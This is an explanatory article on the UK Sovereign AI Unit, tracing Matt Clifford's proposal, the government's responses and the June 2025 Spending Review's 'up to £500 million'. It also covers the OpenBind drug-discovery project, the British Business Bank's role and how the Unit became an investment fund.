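# The UK Sovereign AI Unit: the June 2025 announcement and its £500 million

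## The January 2025 proposal for a sovereign AI unit

The UK Sovereign AI Unit is a government team that helps British artificial intelligence companies grow. Matt Clifford, a technology investor, proposed it as the last of his 50 recommendations to ministers, who accepted it in January 2025 without saying what it would cost. Rachel Reeves, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, announced its funding on 11 June 2025, when HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) gave the science department up to £500 million to create it.

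The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which Peter Kyle headed at the time, controls about two-thirds of the government's research budget and runs many of its digital services. In a Spending Review, the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years. The June 2025 review covered day-to-day spending to 2028-29 and capital investment to 2029-30. The Treasury also named the British Business Bank as a partner for the Unit. This state-owned bank finances smaller British companies and gets its money through the Department for Business and Trade rather than DSIT.

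Frontier AI usually means the most capable general models at a given time, which only a few companies can afford to train. Kyle used the term in roughly that sense when he commissioned Clifford's report in July 2024. In that statement, the UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), he promised rules on frontier systems that would apply only to "the small number of developers of the most powerful AI models". Clifford used the term more broadly to include AI for science, robotics and "embodied AI" (systems that act through a physical machine) as well as the large models behind chatbots, which gives a medium-sized country more areas in which to compete.

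Clifford defined sovereign compute as computing power that the public sector owns or allocates, but he never defined sovereign AI. On the day of the Spending Review, a parliamentarian asked DSIT what it meant by the phrase. Clark, a DSIT minister, replied eight days later in a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), that it meant Britain's ability to "access, influence or control" critical capabilities, both in their development and in their use. Because access is enough under this definition, a country that rents American models on dependable terms might qualify alongside one that builds its own. *Navigating AI Sovereignty* (2025), a brief from ai@cam at the University of Cambridge, instead emphasises keeping the ability to make strategic choices about how AI develops and how people use it domestically. Neither definition requires any British-owned companies, although Clifford's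 proposal was mostly about companies.

### Clifford's last recommendation

In *UK AI Opportunities Action Plan and government response published*, Whittaker introduces Clifford as co-founder and chair of the investor Entrepreneur First and chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, the state's funder of high-risk research. Kyle had asked him how to grow the AI sector, spread the use of AI, build computing infrastructure and attract talent. Kyle's request did not mention a state body that would buy stakes in companies, and Clifford seems to have added that idea himself.

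The UK government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) as an official paper on 13 January 2025, though Clifford wrote it in the first person. The first 49 recommendations cover supercomputers, data, skills, regulation, and the use of AI in public services and business. The fiftieth is the only one in a section headed "Secure our future with homegrown AI". In it, Clifford asked ministers to set up a unit called UK Sovereign AI, which could partner with private companies and would have a mandate of "maximising the UK's stake in frontier AI".

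Clifford wanted the unit to act something like an investor. It would first decide which areas of AI research mattered most strategically, then make "concentrated bets" in them. A bet might mean helping an entrepreneur start a company, backing a start-up that needed to grow, or doing a deal with a company already at the frontier. The unit would need to be able to create joint ventures and to invest in, incubate and spin out AI companies. Clifford suggested that it or its public-sector partners might join funding rounds or give advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product before anyone has made it. He singled out AI for science, partly because Britain already has the researchers and partly because the state holds assets that are unusually valuable in that field.

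The Plan proposed that the unit offer new and established frontier companies five kinds of support, starting with direct investment. The unit would also provide computing sites in the UK, including in AI Growth Zones (areas with quicker planning approval and better access to power), and secure more capacity from allied countries. It would package the most valuable UK-owned data sets and give companies "responsible access" to them. Its support for recruitment would go beyond visas. It would help organisations working on national priorities to hire from abroad, and would headhunt promising founders and chief executives and persuade them to move to Britain with their teams. The fifth kind of support was close collaboration with the national security community.

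In exchange, the unit was to secure economic upside for the UK and some influence over the governance of frontier AI. Clifford did not say how it would obtain either. He proposed no terms, which the unit would need if it supplied a data set or a grid connection rather than buying shares, because shares come with a claim on future profits and sometimes a seat on the board.

### The case for an "AI maker"

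Clifford's slogan for the proposal was that Britain must be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". In support, he wrote that companies had trained the frontier models of 2024 with 10,000 times more computing power than those of 2019, and that similar growth was likely by 2029. If progress continued at the pace of the previous five years, he argued, AI would be "a dominant factor in economic performance and national security" by then.

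Ten-thousandfold growth in five years is a little over sixfold a year. A footnote elsewhere in the Plan, on public supercomputers, assumes that computing needs grow fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold over the same period. The case for national champions therefore relies on the higher of two growth rates, though even the lower one would mean a large increase.

Whoever decides how AI systems operate and which values they reflect, including how much weight safety gets, will greatly influence everyone else's lives. Clifford concluded that a country needs companies at the frontier if it wants a part in those decisions. He did not think the market would supply them, because the leading firms were too far ahead for private investors alone to back a new challenger, "especially in the next 2 to 3 years".

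The proposal therefore called for a more active state than Britain is used to. Clifford wrote that producing national champions would take something closer to Japan's MITI or Singapore's Economic Development Board in the 1960s than to the "invisible hand". After the Second World War, MITI, the Ministry of International Trade and Industry, set industrial policy, helped Japanese firms get foreign technology and coordinated research at home, according to Newstex's *UK government betting big on AI*. The Singaporean board is better known for courting foreign multinationals. Clifford mentioned both in one sentence without distinguishing between them, and his package of tools combines support for domestic firms with efforts to attract foreign ones. He also did not discuss how much MITI contributed to Japan's growth, which economists still dispute.

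Just Security, an American law and policy journal, saw a closer comparison in the US Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. That comparison fits the security part of the package better than the investment part.

Clifford answered doubts about the forecast by arguing that underinvesting was much riskier than overinvesting, because even if AI progress slowed, Britain would still gain from using existing systems and from better infrastructure and a larger pool of talent. This is a good argument for supercomputers and training courses, but a weaker one for the fiftieth recommendation, because a stake in a would-be frontier company may be worth very little if the company never reaches the frontier.

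The Prime Minister, Keir Starmer, took up the slogan on the morning of publication, asking in *PM speech on AI Opportunities Action Plan* whether Britain would be "AI maker or AI taker" (Starmer, 2025). He said he disagreed with the previous Conservative government about the role of the state, which he thought should do more than look after safety "and leave the rest to the market". He told frontier companies that Britain wanted to be the best state partner they could find anywhere, and he brought Clifford into Downing Street as an adviser. He did not mention the new unit.

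Nobody settled which companies would count as makers. In the House of Commons that afternoon, Kyle called for "our own Googles and Microsofts" shortly after praising Google DeepMind, which Google's American parent owns, as a British success story (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Clifford had also put DeepMind among the "local AI winners". Part of the case for building a new champion no longer holds if a foreign-owned laboratory in London already counts as a local winner, and if it doesn't, Britain had further to go than the speeches suggested.

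### The government's reply

The UK government published its *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025) on the same day and marked the fiftieth recommendation "Agree". According to *AI Opportunities Action Plan is published*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, it was one of 47 recommendations that ministers accepted outright. They partly agreed to two others and had already opened a consultation on the remaining one, about copyright. Kyle nonetheless told MPs that the government was accepting all 50.

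The government agreed to Clifford's recommendation but changed the wording. It called his "unit" a "new function", and its response never uses his name for it, UK Sovereign AI, even where it restates his recommendation almost word for word. It also changed the mandate. Clifford wanted the unit to maximise the UK's stake, while the government wanted the function to strengthen "sovereign AI capabilities by supporting national champions at the frontier of AI". A team could fully meet the government's aim by helping a British company thrive, yet leave the public with no share of the proceeds and no influence over the technology. The government did mention a window of opportunity "to secure a stake", but it dropped Clifford's proposal that companies give something back in return for help.

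The tools shrank too. The response lists four ways in which the function would work with AI companies:

- using AI Growth Zones to support them, and making sure that new computing capacity went to strategic uses;
- "exploring" whether to open high-potential data sets to them, together with the planned National Data Library;
- supporting leading AI specialists who move to Britain to join them;
- helping them to build relationships with the national security community.

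The government's list omits direct investment, the first item in Clifford's package, along with joint ventures and advance market commitments. The list began with the word "including", so the government had not ruled them out. But Kyle didn't mention capital either, in the Commons or in his written statement, the UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). The statement promised a "new dedicated team" with the agility of the Vaccines Task Force, the group that secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. The team would use every tool the government had to get companies the compute, data and talent they needed. Someone who read only the government's side of the exchange would have expected a team that used its connections to help companies, with little reason to expect a fund.

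The government said it would provide further details by spring 2025, but it gave no figure for the function. It did not mention the Spending Review beside this recommendation, though it did beside the one on the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. The closing section says only that ministers would keep developing their response to the whole Plan ahead of the Review. techUK, the technology industry's trade body, understood this to mean that funding would come later. *The UK's AI moment*, published by techUK, welcomed the Plan, called the coming Review "a crucial milestone", and quoted techUK's chief executive, Julian David, as saying that industry would want more detail on how the government would act within six months.

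Alan Mak, the Conservative spokesman, told Kyle that the plan contained no new funding and asked which existing projects would lose money to pay for it. Kyle gave no sum, even for the team he had announced a few minutes earlier. He instead criticised the Conservatives for the same omission, because they had promised a supercomputer without budgeting for it. When ministers say they will deliver something, he said, "it is pretty basic stuff to allocate the resources".

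Three days later the House of Lords debated the same statement. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, called the Plan "a wish list rather than a plan at present" and asked where the public money would come from and over what period (Parallel Parliament, 2025). Lord Vallance, the science minister, answered that it was "a fully funded programme" but that the government would then "need to go into a spending review". The documents contain no budget for the fiftieth recommendation, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that the programme was fully funded.

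On 4 February, Mak asked DSIT what the budget for UK Sovereign AI was (Beyond the Vote, *Written questions by Mak*). In an answer on 12 May, the department again used the word "unit" and returned to Clifford's mandate of maximising the UK's stake, but it still promised details only "in due course" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Its one example of progress was a partnership with Anthropic, an American company.

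On 5 June, a member of the Lords told ministers that "by my calculation, spring is over", referring to the deadline they had set themselves. The peer also asked what powers the unit would have to invest directly in companies, create joint ventures or give advance market commitments. The January response had left out these powers. Westminster Brief's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* reproduces the exchange.

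## What was said at London Tech Week, 9 and 10 June 2025

Lord Vallance replied to Lord Clement-Jones that spring was "nearly over" and that more information would follow the Spending Review, which was then six days away. According to Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament, he said Lord Clement-Jones had raised the right points, but he did not say whether the unit would be able to invest in companies. London Tech Week, an annual technology conference at Olympia in west London, opened during those six days. Starmer and Kyle both gave speeches there about AI, but neither mentioned the Sovereign AI Unit or the £500 million. The Unit appeared only in a press release about drug discovery.

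### The two speeches

In *Prime Minister's remarks at London Tech Week 2025*, Starmer (2025) announced on Monday 9 June that the government would put another £1 billion into computing power, to increase it 20-fold. He said this meant Britain could be "an AI maker, not just an AI taker". Clifford had used the slogan in January to argue for British companies at the frontier, while Starmer used it about supercomputers. Much of the rest of his speech was about skills, planning and public services. He announced a partnership with 11 companies to train 7.5 million workers in AI by 2030, and £185 million for technology education.

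The £1 billion was for the AI Research Resource, the network of public supercomputers that the government offers mainly to researchers. At the time it consisted of two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), which Kyle published in July, sets out plans to increase capacity from 21 AI exaFLOPS in 2025 to 420 by 2030, where one exaFLOP is a quintillion calculations a second. Spending is to rise gradually and pass £300 million in 2029.

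Twentyfold growth in five years is about 1.8-fold a year. The computing power needed to train frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2019 and 2024, according to figures from the research institute Epoch AI in Sifted's *Keir Starmer courts tech leaders at exclusive party* (2025). If that pace continued, Britain's public network would be far bigger in 2030 than in 2025 but further behind the frontier. The gap matters less for most of the network's users, such as the University College London researchers who were using Isambard-AI to develop a model that reads prostate scans. But the £1 billion was unlikely to produce a British rival to the largest AI companies.

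On the Tuesday, Kyle (2025), in *Peter Kyle's speech at London Tech Week 2025*, said Britain should not be content to buy new technologies "off the shelf". "We make them here," he said, referring to six fields that included AI, quantum computing and semiconductors. He also said that in the Britain Labour inherited, businesses wondered whether to stay "because they just couldn't access the capital they needed to grow". He did not mention a fund for AI companies at that point, though it would have been relevant. The achievements he went on to list were in planning, regulation and digital services.

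Ministers revealed some of the Review's figures before it was published. Starmer's £1 billion came from the Review, as DSIT confirmed in July, and Kyle quoted its £86 billion total for research and development a day early. Ministers may have held back other figures to leave the Chancellor something to announce.

### What Kyle said about the Unit that summer

DSIT's *UK to become world leader in drug discovery* is dated 9 June but was written for the day of Kyle's speech. In it, DSIT announced that its "newly established Sovereign AI Unit" would put up to £8 million into a project called OpenBind. Kyle launched OpenBind on stage without mentioning who was paying for it.

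It is unclear how new the Unit was. In his written answer of 12 May, Vallance still referred to setting it up as a future commitment, which suggests that DSIT did so within the next four weeks. But Leong (2025), a government whip in the Lords, wrote to Baroness Kidron that the Unit had existed for a year. His letter is dated January 2025 but mentions the £500 million, so he evidently wrote it in January 2026. He was probably counting from the day ministers accepted Clifford's recommendation.

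Kyle kept arguing for the Unit over the summer, mostly without naming it. Five days after the Spending Review, in *Peter Kyle's speech at Giant Ideas* (2025), he celebrated OpenBind and the £1 billion for compute. He also said the state could build AI itself as well as back others who do, but his example was a chatbot for the government's website.

He did name the Unit in a written statement to MPs on 21 July, the UK Parliament's *Publication of the UK Compute Roadmap* (2025). He promised it dedicated time on the public supercomputers and made computing technology one of the areas it would back. According to the roadmap, this meant supporting research into new kinds of computing so that British companies in the field could grow into "global leaders". The UK government's *Engines of AI primed to accelerate new breakthroughs, economic growth*, released by DSIT four days earlier, described the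 Unit as "backed with £500 million", omitting the earlier "up to". It also disclosed that the Unit had started a second activity, a pilot supporting academics using Isambard-AI for the biosciences, advanced materials and basic AI research.

Also on 21 July, the government signed an agreement with OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT. Kyle said the deal would give "our country agency over how this world-changing technology moves forward", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI and UK Government Partner on AI Infrastructure and Deployment*. Dependable access to a foreign company's models can count as sovereign AI under the definition Clark gave in June, but it is hard to reconcile with "We make them here".

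Kyle put the case most forcefully on 3 September, when he warned in *Peter Kyle's Mansion House Speech 2025* (Kyle, 2025) that without an AI ecosystem of its own Britain would "always be beholden to others" and would end up "buying off-the-shelf, from overseas". He said he would not accept that for military technology, the NHS or data protection. He then went through the government's programmes for skills, supercomputers, data and AI Growth Zones, but again did not mention the Unit. According to Hansard, Vallance told the Lords the same day that the government had set up a unit with up to £500 million to support "promising companies".

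### OpenBind, the Unit's first visible project

Many drugs are small molecules that work by attaching to a protein in the body and changing what it does. To design one, chemists want to know how the molecule sits against the protein (the structure) and how tightly it binds (the affinity). OpenBind is a consortium of scientists who plan to measure both on a much larger scale than anyone has before.

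The work takes place at Diamond Light Source in Oxfordshire, a ring-shaped machine that accelerates electrons until they give off extremely bright light. *Diamond will host a pioneering AI-driven drug discovery consortium* (2025) describes combining automated chemistry, which supplies test compounds quickly, with high-throughput X-ray crystallography. Scientists fire X-rays at a crystal of the protein with the compound attached and work out the positions of the atoms from how the rays scatter. The target is more than 500,000 structures and affinity measurements in five years. DSIT put this at 20 times all the public data of the past half-century, which implies that scientists had only about 25,000 public examples to work with.

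An AI model learns to predict whether a molecule will bind from cases where researchers have already measured the result. Mohammed AlQuraishi of Columbia University, an OpenBind leader who founded the open-source modelling project OpenFold, blamed a "severe paucity of data" for the difficulty of predicting these structures. Ed Griffen of the drug-design company MedChemica, another OpenBind leader, said researchers also cannot reliably tell from a structure how strong the binding will be. A model can learn that relationship only from many examples that include both the structure and the binding strength.

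The quality of the data matters too. Frank von Delft, who runs the crystallography programme at Diamond, said experimenters had so far produced such data as a "byproduct" of answering their own questions. OpenBind would choose what to measure in order to improve the models, and AlQuraishi expected OpenFold to help pick the molecules that would improve predictions most. If the project works, chemists could test candidates on a computer first and make only the best ones.

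DSIT claimed that this could cut the cost of developing drugs by up to £100 billion, but it did not say over what period or how it had reached the figure. Drugs would still need clinical trials even if predictions of binding improved. Apart from Kyle, everyone DSIT quoted praising OpenBind belonged to the consortium, hosted it or ran a company on the list of possible co-investors.

The project needed co-investors. Its £8 million comes to £16 for each of the 500,000 structures, which can hardly cover the full programme even with the machine already built. DSIT planned a meeting at 10 Downing Street with possible funders, including Isomorphic Labs, the drug-discovery company led by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Genentech, part of the Swiss group Roche.

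OpenBind is an odd first project for a unit meant to maximise the UK's stake in frontier AI, because its data set is to be open. An American or Swiss company can train on it as freely as a British one. The Unit gets no shares in whatever these companies make from the data, so in June 2025 it was behaving more like a research funder than an investor. The project fits other parts of Clifford's proposal well, since he had singled out AI for science and wanted the unit to offer companies valuable data. However, he was thinking of data the country already owned, whereas OpenBind creates new data. DSIT maintained that the investment would secure "critical influence" over the sector but did not explain how. The people who run the experiments do at least decide which proteins to study first.

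### Nvidia's forum

On 9 June, Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the chips used to train AI, launched a second body with "sovereign AI" in its name. The UK Sovereign AI Industry Forum included six large British companies: Babcock, BAE Systems, Barclays, BT, National Grid and Standard Chartered. Nvidia's *'AI Maker, Not an AI Taker'*, titled after Starmer's slogan, lists two aims for the forum, to advance sovereign AI infrastructure and to speed up the growth of British AI start-ups.

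These aims overlap with the Unit's, and Kyle publicly welcomed the forum, so the Unit and the forum are easy to confuse. The Unit is a team of civil servants spending public money, while the forum is a group of businesses that Nvidia convenes. Nvidia's announcement mentions neither government funding nor the Unit. Nvidia also has a commercial interest, and along with the forum it publicised promises by two cloud companies, Nscale and Nebius, to install 10,000 and 4,000 of its newest chips in Britain. An AI system running on those chips would be sovereign in the sense that the computers are in Britain.

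The announcements were easy to confuse. City AM's *London Tech Week* credited the forum with a pledge to increase British computing capability 20 times, which was the government's target for its own network. It also credited the forum with a £1.5 billion investment, which matches the sum Starmer had announced from Liquidity, a private lender opening its European headquarters in London.

### The press and the question of capital

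Journalists wrote mostly about computing power. Computer Weekly's *Starmer opens London Tech Week with £1bn AI boost* (2025) led with the £1 billion, then covered skills and Nvidia's forum, but did not mention the Unit. Goodman, in the *Law Gazette*, thought the investments impressive but said strong digital infrastructure was missing. She quoted Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had called Britain "the largest AI ecosystem in the world without its own infrastructure" while sharing a stage with Starmer. Huang had a commercial interest in saying so, because Nvidia makes hardware for AI infrastructure, but many people in the British industry shared his view.

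Sifted, which covers European start-ups, found less enthusiasm. One venture capitalist asked its reporter "Is this it?" about the £1 billion, and another called the sum "weak". Some in the industry pointed out that the government was restoring money it had scrapped the previous August. Sifted also noted that France had announced more than €100 billion of AI infrastructure at the start of the year, compared with Britain's £14 billion.

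One founder told Sifted that computing power was not the main problem. The founder said start-ups building technology that needs a lot of it "really, really need" investors who can invest more as their costs grow, and that the government had known this for years without acting. Two sales to American companies that week supported the point. The chip company Qualcomm agreed to buy the semiconductor firm Alphawave for $2.4 billion, and IonQ agreed to pay $1.1 billion for Oxford Ionics, which builds quantum computers.

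The government partly answered the founder a day later in the Spending Review, with up to £500 million for the Unit and more money for the British Business Bank. It recognised that companies needed capital as well as computers. But the Unit had to spread its money over several years and many companies. The full £500 million, then worth about $675 million, would have covered about three-fifths of the price of Oxford Ionics. A company's sale price is not the same as the capital it needs to stay independent, but the comparison gives some idea of the scale.

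On 25 June, the Liberal Democrat MP Danny Chambers asked how the government would stop start-ups from leaving for Silicon Valley. Chris Bryant, the minister standing in for Kyle, who was in Singapore, replied that the government was giving the British Business Bank much more power to invest and did not mention the Sovereign AI Unit, according to Hansard.

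## What the Spending Review of 11 June 2025 funded

In the Spending Review's chapter on growth, HM Treasury allocated £2 billion to AI from 2026-27 to 2029-30 to "build the UK's sovereign AI capabilities". The money would expand the AI Research Resource at least 20-fold and back "UK AI companies to grow and scale" through the new Unit. In the section on DSIT's budget, the Treasury provided up to £500 million to create the Unit, which was to work with the British Business Bank and "support the emergence of national AI champions".

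These descriptions suggest rather different funds. Almost any promising young company wants to grow and scale, so a fund with that aim could make many small investments. Few companies become national champions, and a fund that hopes to produce one has to put a lot of money into each of its favourites, as Clifford had recommended. Spread evenly over the four years, £500 million is £125 million a year, enough for 25 stakes of £5 million or five of £25 million.

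The Treasury did not say in either passage which kind of fund it meant. It did not define "champion" or say whether a "UK AI company" needs British owners or only a British office. It gave no criteria for choosing companies, no yearly amounts, and no split between grants and shares.

The Spending Review gave a little more detail on two other £500 million schemes in DSIT's budget. The R&D Missions Accelerator Programme was expected to bring in another £1.5 billion from private investors. For the local innovation fund, a footnote states that only £410 million of the total falls within the four years. The passages on the Unit include no target for private money and no footnote on how much of its £500 million falls within that period.

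### What "up to" commits the government to

The commitment of "up to" £500 million sets a maximum but no minimum. The government could spend £300 million on the Unit, or much less, and still keep its word, provided that the Unit existed.

HM Treasury did not explain the phrase in these paragraphs, but the wording of its other promises to DSIT varied. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency was to get "at least £1 billion", the AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) £240 million with no qualifier, and a new supercomputer in Edinburgh up to £750 million. The government therefore promised the research agency a minimum, but it could give the Unit only £400 million over the period without breaking its promise.

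A ceiling makes some sense for an investor. Nobody could know in June 2025 how many suitable companies would want the government as a shareholder, or on what terms, and a fund that must spend a fixed sum by a fixed date is in a weak bargaining position. But a ceiling also lets ministers shrink a programme without announcing a cut. The Treasury set a ceiling in the same wording for port investment at Port Talbot, promising up to £80 million "subject to final due diligence".

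The way Parliament approves spending makes that easier. DSIT (2026) explained in a memorandum on its 2026-27 budget that Parliament votes each year on a few large totals, such as all of the department's capital spending. Allocations within those totals can change during the year, and ministers decide what to do with a programme's unspent money. The Treasury also expected to hold another Spending Review in 2027, well before the four years ended.

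Ministers and officials have not always kept the qualifier "up to". Kanishka Narayan, a junior DSIT minister, included it that September when answering an MP's question about the Unit's progress (Narayan (2025), in *Sovereign AI Unit*). In October another minister told the Lords that the Unit was "backed by £500 million at the Spending Review" (Lloyd (2025), in *Government Departments*). Liz Kendall, who had replaced Kyle as Science Secretary, again gave the figure as a maximum in a December letter to a Commons committee (Kendall (2025)), and DSIT's annual report still did so in July 2026 (DSIT (2026)). Lloyd's omission seems to be loose drafting, since no new decision lay behind it.

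### Running costs, grants and shares

Departments have separate budgets for day-to-day spending, which officials call "resource", and for capital. Resource covers costs within the year, such as salaries, while capital pays for things whose value lasts longer. According to DSIT, its capital budget includes research and development. A grant to a university laboratory can therefore count as capital even if the government owns nothing at the end of it.

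Loans and share purchases are a separate line within capital, called financial transactions. If the government buys £10 million of shares in a company instead of giving it a grant, it holds an asset that it may be able to sell. HM Treasury noted that the government's fiscal rules recognise such assets, which encourages investments that could earn a return. Reeves had changed the rules the previous autumn, giving departments a reason to buy shares where they might once have given grants. The Treasury requires each investment to produce either a financial return or a clear benefit for taxpayers, and promises an annual report on how the government's assets perform.

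The Treasury gave DSIT these budgets:

| £ billion | 2026-27 | 2027-28 | 2028-29 | 2029-30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day-to-day | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | not set |
| Capital | 15.1 | 15.7 | 15.8 | 16.2 |
| of which financial transactions | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Total | 15.9 | 16.4 | 16.5 | not set |

The financial transactions add up to about £0.9 billion, but the Treasury rounded each year's figure to the nearest £100 million, so the true total could be nearly £200 million higher or lower. If the Unit spent its whole £500 million on shares, it would use more than half of the £0.9 billion. DSIT could fund this, but the same budget has to cover all its other loans and investments, and the Treasury did not say how much was for the Unit.

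Public Sector Executive later reported that the Unit had a £282 million offer to support research and development. If that comes out of the same £500 million, at most £218 million remains for everything else, including buying shares.

In 2029-30, the last column of the table, the Unit could have capital to invest, but in June 2025 nobody had yet set the day-to-day budget that would normally pay the people who choose the investments.

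Narayan confirmed in September 2025 that the money would start "from next April", the beginning of the 2026-27 financial year. He also said the Unit had already invested the £8 million in OpenBind, so at least the first part of that sum presumably came from DSIT's existing budget.

### How large the sum is

At £125 million a year, the Unit would take about 0.8% of DSIT's £15.9 billion budget for 2026-27. That is a small share for a programme that ministers later presented as the centre of their sovereign AI policy, but most of DSIT's budget goes to research funding that the department could not easily divert.

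The Unit probably did not start out spending £125 million a year. DSIT expected capital spending in the division responsible for AI to rise by £150.3 million in 2026-27, mainly because of the public supercomputers and "Sovereign AI, including equity investments". If £125 million of that rise were for the Unit, only about £25 million would remain for expanding the supercomputers. Either the Unit's spending was due to grow over time, or savings elsewhere in the division offset part of a larger increase.

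Within the £2 billion for AI, the Unit's share is a quarter. HM Treasury listed it beside three other items:

- the twentyfold expansion of the AI Research Resource, with no figure;
- £240 million for the AI Security Institute;
- £48 million for the Tech Expert programme, which pays for university courses and scholarships in AI.

The Unit could therefore receive about twice as much as the AI Security Institute and ten times as much as Tech Expert. Those three items and Starmer's £1 billion for computing power add up to roughly £1.79 billion. The remaining £210 million or so would have to pay for anything else the government does under Clifford's plan, including an AI Adoption Fund for which the Treasury gave no figure.

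The Unit's £500 million is a maximum, so the Treasury could move some of that money to the public supercomputers and still spend the promised £2 billion on AI. The Treasury's description of building "sovereign AI capabilities" covers both.

### The British Business Bank's part

The Treasury wrote only that the Unit would be "working with" the bank. That could mean the bank would hold the shares, help choose companies, invest its own money alongside the Unit's, or give advice.

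The rules on financial transactions make the first of these plausible. HM Treasury wanted "expert public financial institutions" to handle large and complex deals, and named the bank as one of them. DSIT mostly funds research, so it had reason to use the bank's expertise. Narayan was clearer than the Treasury's text in a September answer, saying that the Unit would support companies with "investment via the British Business Bank" and other government tools, such as procurement, regulation, data and computing power. By May 2026 the plan had changed, and shares were to go through British Technology Investments, a company that DSIT already owned (Narayan (2026), in *Sovereign AI Fund*).

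The Spending Review also raised the bank's total financial capacity to £25.6 billion, about 50 times the Unit's maximum. The two figures measure different things, because capacity includes £8 billion of guarantees, which cost nothing unless the losses they cover occur. It also includes money the bank can lend or invest again once earlier customers repay it.

It is fairer to compare the Unit's £500 million with the £2.9 billion of new capital that the Treasury gave the bank, which is about six times as much. The bank was due to invest around £2.5 billion a year, 20 times the Unit's average. For most British start-ups looking for public money, including many AI companies, the bank's expansion mattered more. The Unit's advantage was that it could combine money with the other kinds of help on Narayan's list.

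### From a stake in frontier AI to national champions

Clifford had asked for a unit that would maximise "the UK's stake in frontier AI". Ministers replied in January that they would support national champions "at the frontier of AI", but did not mention a stake. In June HM Treasury dropped the reference to the frontier too, and wrote only of "national AI champions". It used the word "frontier" elsewhere in the same list, to describe the AI Security Institute's research.

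Taken literally, the June wording is much easier to satisfy. A British company that sells excellent AI software to hospitals or law firms could become a national champion without training a frontier model. The lower bar may be realistic, because the largest American companies spend far more than £125 million a year on computing power, and a unit of this size could not have paid for a rival to them. It could substantially help a company that designs chips, builds robots or applies AI to chemistry, and Clifford's broad definition of the frontier included AI for science and robotics.

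The change also weakens the case for the Unit. Clifford wanted Britain to have companies at the frontier because he expected them to influence how the most powerful systems behave. A successful supplier of legal software would pay taxes and employ people, but it would give Britain no influence over what the leading laboratories build.

Dropping the "stake" from the mandate may matter less than it seems, because the public would still get a claim on future profits if the Unit bought shares. But the June text does not require the Unit to buy any.

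The shorter wording in the Spending Review may not have signalled a change in the mandate. The Treasury wrote in introducing its list that the money would implement Clifford's plan "in full", which on its face includes the original mandate, and DSIT had repeated that mandate in Parliament a month earlier. But the shorter wording persisted. Narayan spoke in September of helping start-ups and growing companies "to become national AI champions", and Kendall wrote almost the same in December. She added that Britain needed AI companies able to "compete with incumbents", which is closer to Clifford's ambition, but she did not mention a stake either.

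### The speech and the coverage

In the published version of her speech to the Commons, Reeves said she was providing £2 billion for the AI Action Plan, but she did not mention the Unit or its £500 million. She said "home-grown AI" could help with difficult problems and create good jobs, and then gave the British Business Bank's new capacity (Reeves, 2025, *Spending Review 2025 speech*). The government removed party-political passages before publishing the speech, but these are very unlikely to have included an announcement of new funding.

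She said that in an insecure world "where things are made, and who makes them, matters". This argument would have suited the Unit, but her examples were energy and steel. techUK nonetheless reported that she had linked the £500 million to this theme in her announcements, apparently combining what she said with what the Treasury published.

Most early coverage gave the Unit a line or less. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* led with money for digital government and mentioned the Unit in the Treasury's words, in a list near the end. The law firm Pinsent Masons gave it one clause and also quoted the phrase about champions. The Henry Royce Institute, which works on advanced materials, reproduced the Treasury's paragraphs on AI without comment. Others, including Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses* (2025) and UKTN's *Spending Review* (2025),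 reported the £2 billion but did not mention the Unit. UKTN, which covers British technology companies, the Unit's likely customers, wrote about the bank instead.

These outlets had a few hours to read a long document, and many based their coverage on the speech. Someone who relied on them would have learned that the government was spending more on AI, and perhaps that a new unit existed, but not whether the unit would invest in companies or award grants.

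Experts quoted in the press also looked mainly at the totals. Mark Ferguson of Pinsent Masons called DSIT arguably the biggest winner of the Review, with average growth of 7.4% a year. That figure is the real-terms rise in DSIT's day-to-day budget, which is about a twentieth of its funding. HM Treasury put growth in DSIT's whole budget over the same years at 0.9%. Ferguson's colleague Sarah Cameron welcomed sovereign computing power because it could keep AI available "at times of disruption", which is more an argument for the supercomputers than for the Unit.

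techUK called the Review a good outcome for the industry, though its deputy chief executive, Antony Walker, warned that "the devil will be in the detail". Lavanya Rangarajan of the policy organisation Policy Connect welcomed the AI money too, but wanted legislation to go with it (Rangarajan). John Womersley, a former head of one of Britain's research councils, was more sceptical. He told Times Higher Education that "nice big top-level numbers" would not become generous budgets further down. He was talking about research councils, but his warning fits a programme with a ceiling and no yearly figures.

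The comment closest to the Unit's purpose came from Mark Boost, chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, quoted in *UK Spending Review* (Horton, 2025). He thought the Review was more mixed for technology than it looked, and said that without investment in resilient AI infrastructure, local innovators would "remain beholden to Big Tech". He did not mention the Unit, and he has a commercial interest, since Civo competes with the American cloud companies. He wanted a national digital strategy built on security, sovereignty and fair competition among British firms. Fair competition would be hard to reconcile with the Unit's job of picking a few of those firms as champions.

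## How the commitment became an investment fund, 2025 to 2026

The day after the November 2025 Budget, DSIT announced in *Budget backs technology firms to start-up, scale-up and stay in Britain* that James Wise would chair the Unit. Wise is a partner at Balderton, a London venture capital firm that buys shares in young companies and expects a few large successes to pay for the failures. The Treasury had not said in June whether the Unit would buy shares, but his appointment was a strong sign that it would.

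DSIT now put the money at "almost £500 million" but did not give an exact sum. The new wording sounds firmer than "up to", as if officials had settled on a sum just below the maximum. In its January 2026 progress report on Clifford's plan, the UK government went back to "up to", using it all four times it gave the figure.

In the same document, ministers revived Clifford's aim of maximising "the UK's stake in frontier AI", which the Treasury had left out in June. The Unit's work so far hardly matched that aim, and ministers did not report that the public had gained a share in any company. It had given supercomputer time to researchers and start-ups, including the Cambridge team behind MACE, a model for simulating materials. It had also put its £8 million into OpenBind and helped expand the Encode Fellowship, a scheme for AI talent run by the investor Pillar VC and the Advanced Research and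 Invention Agency.

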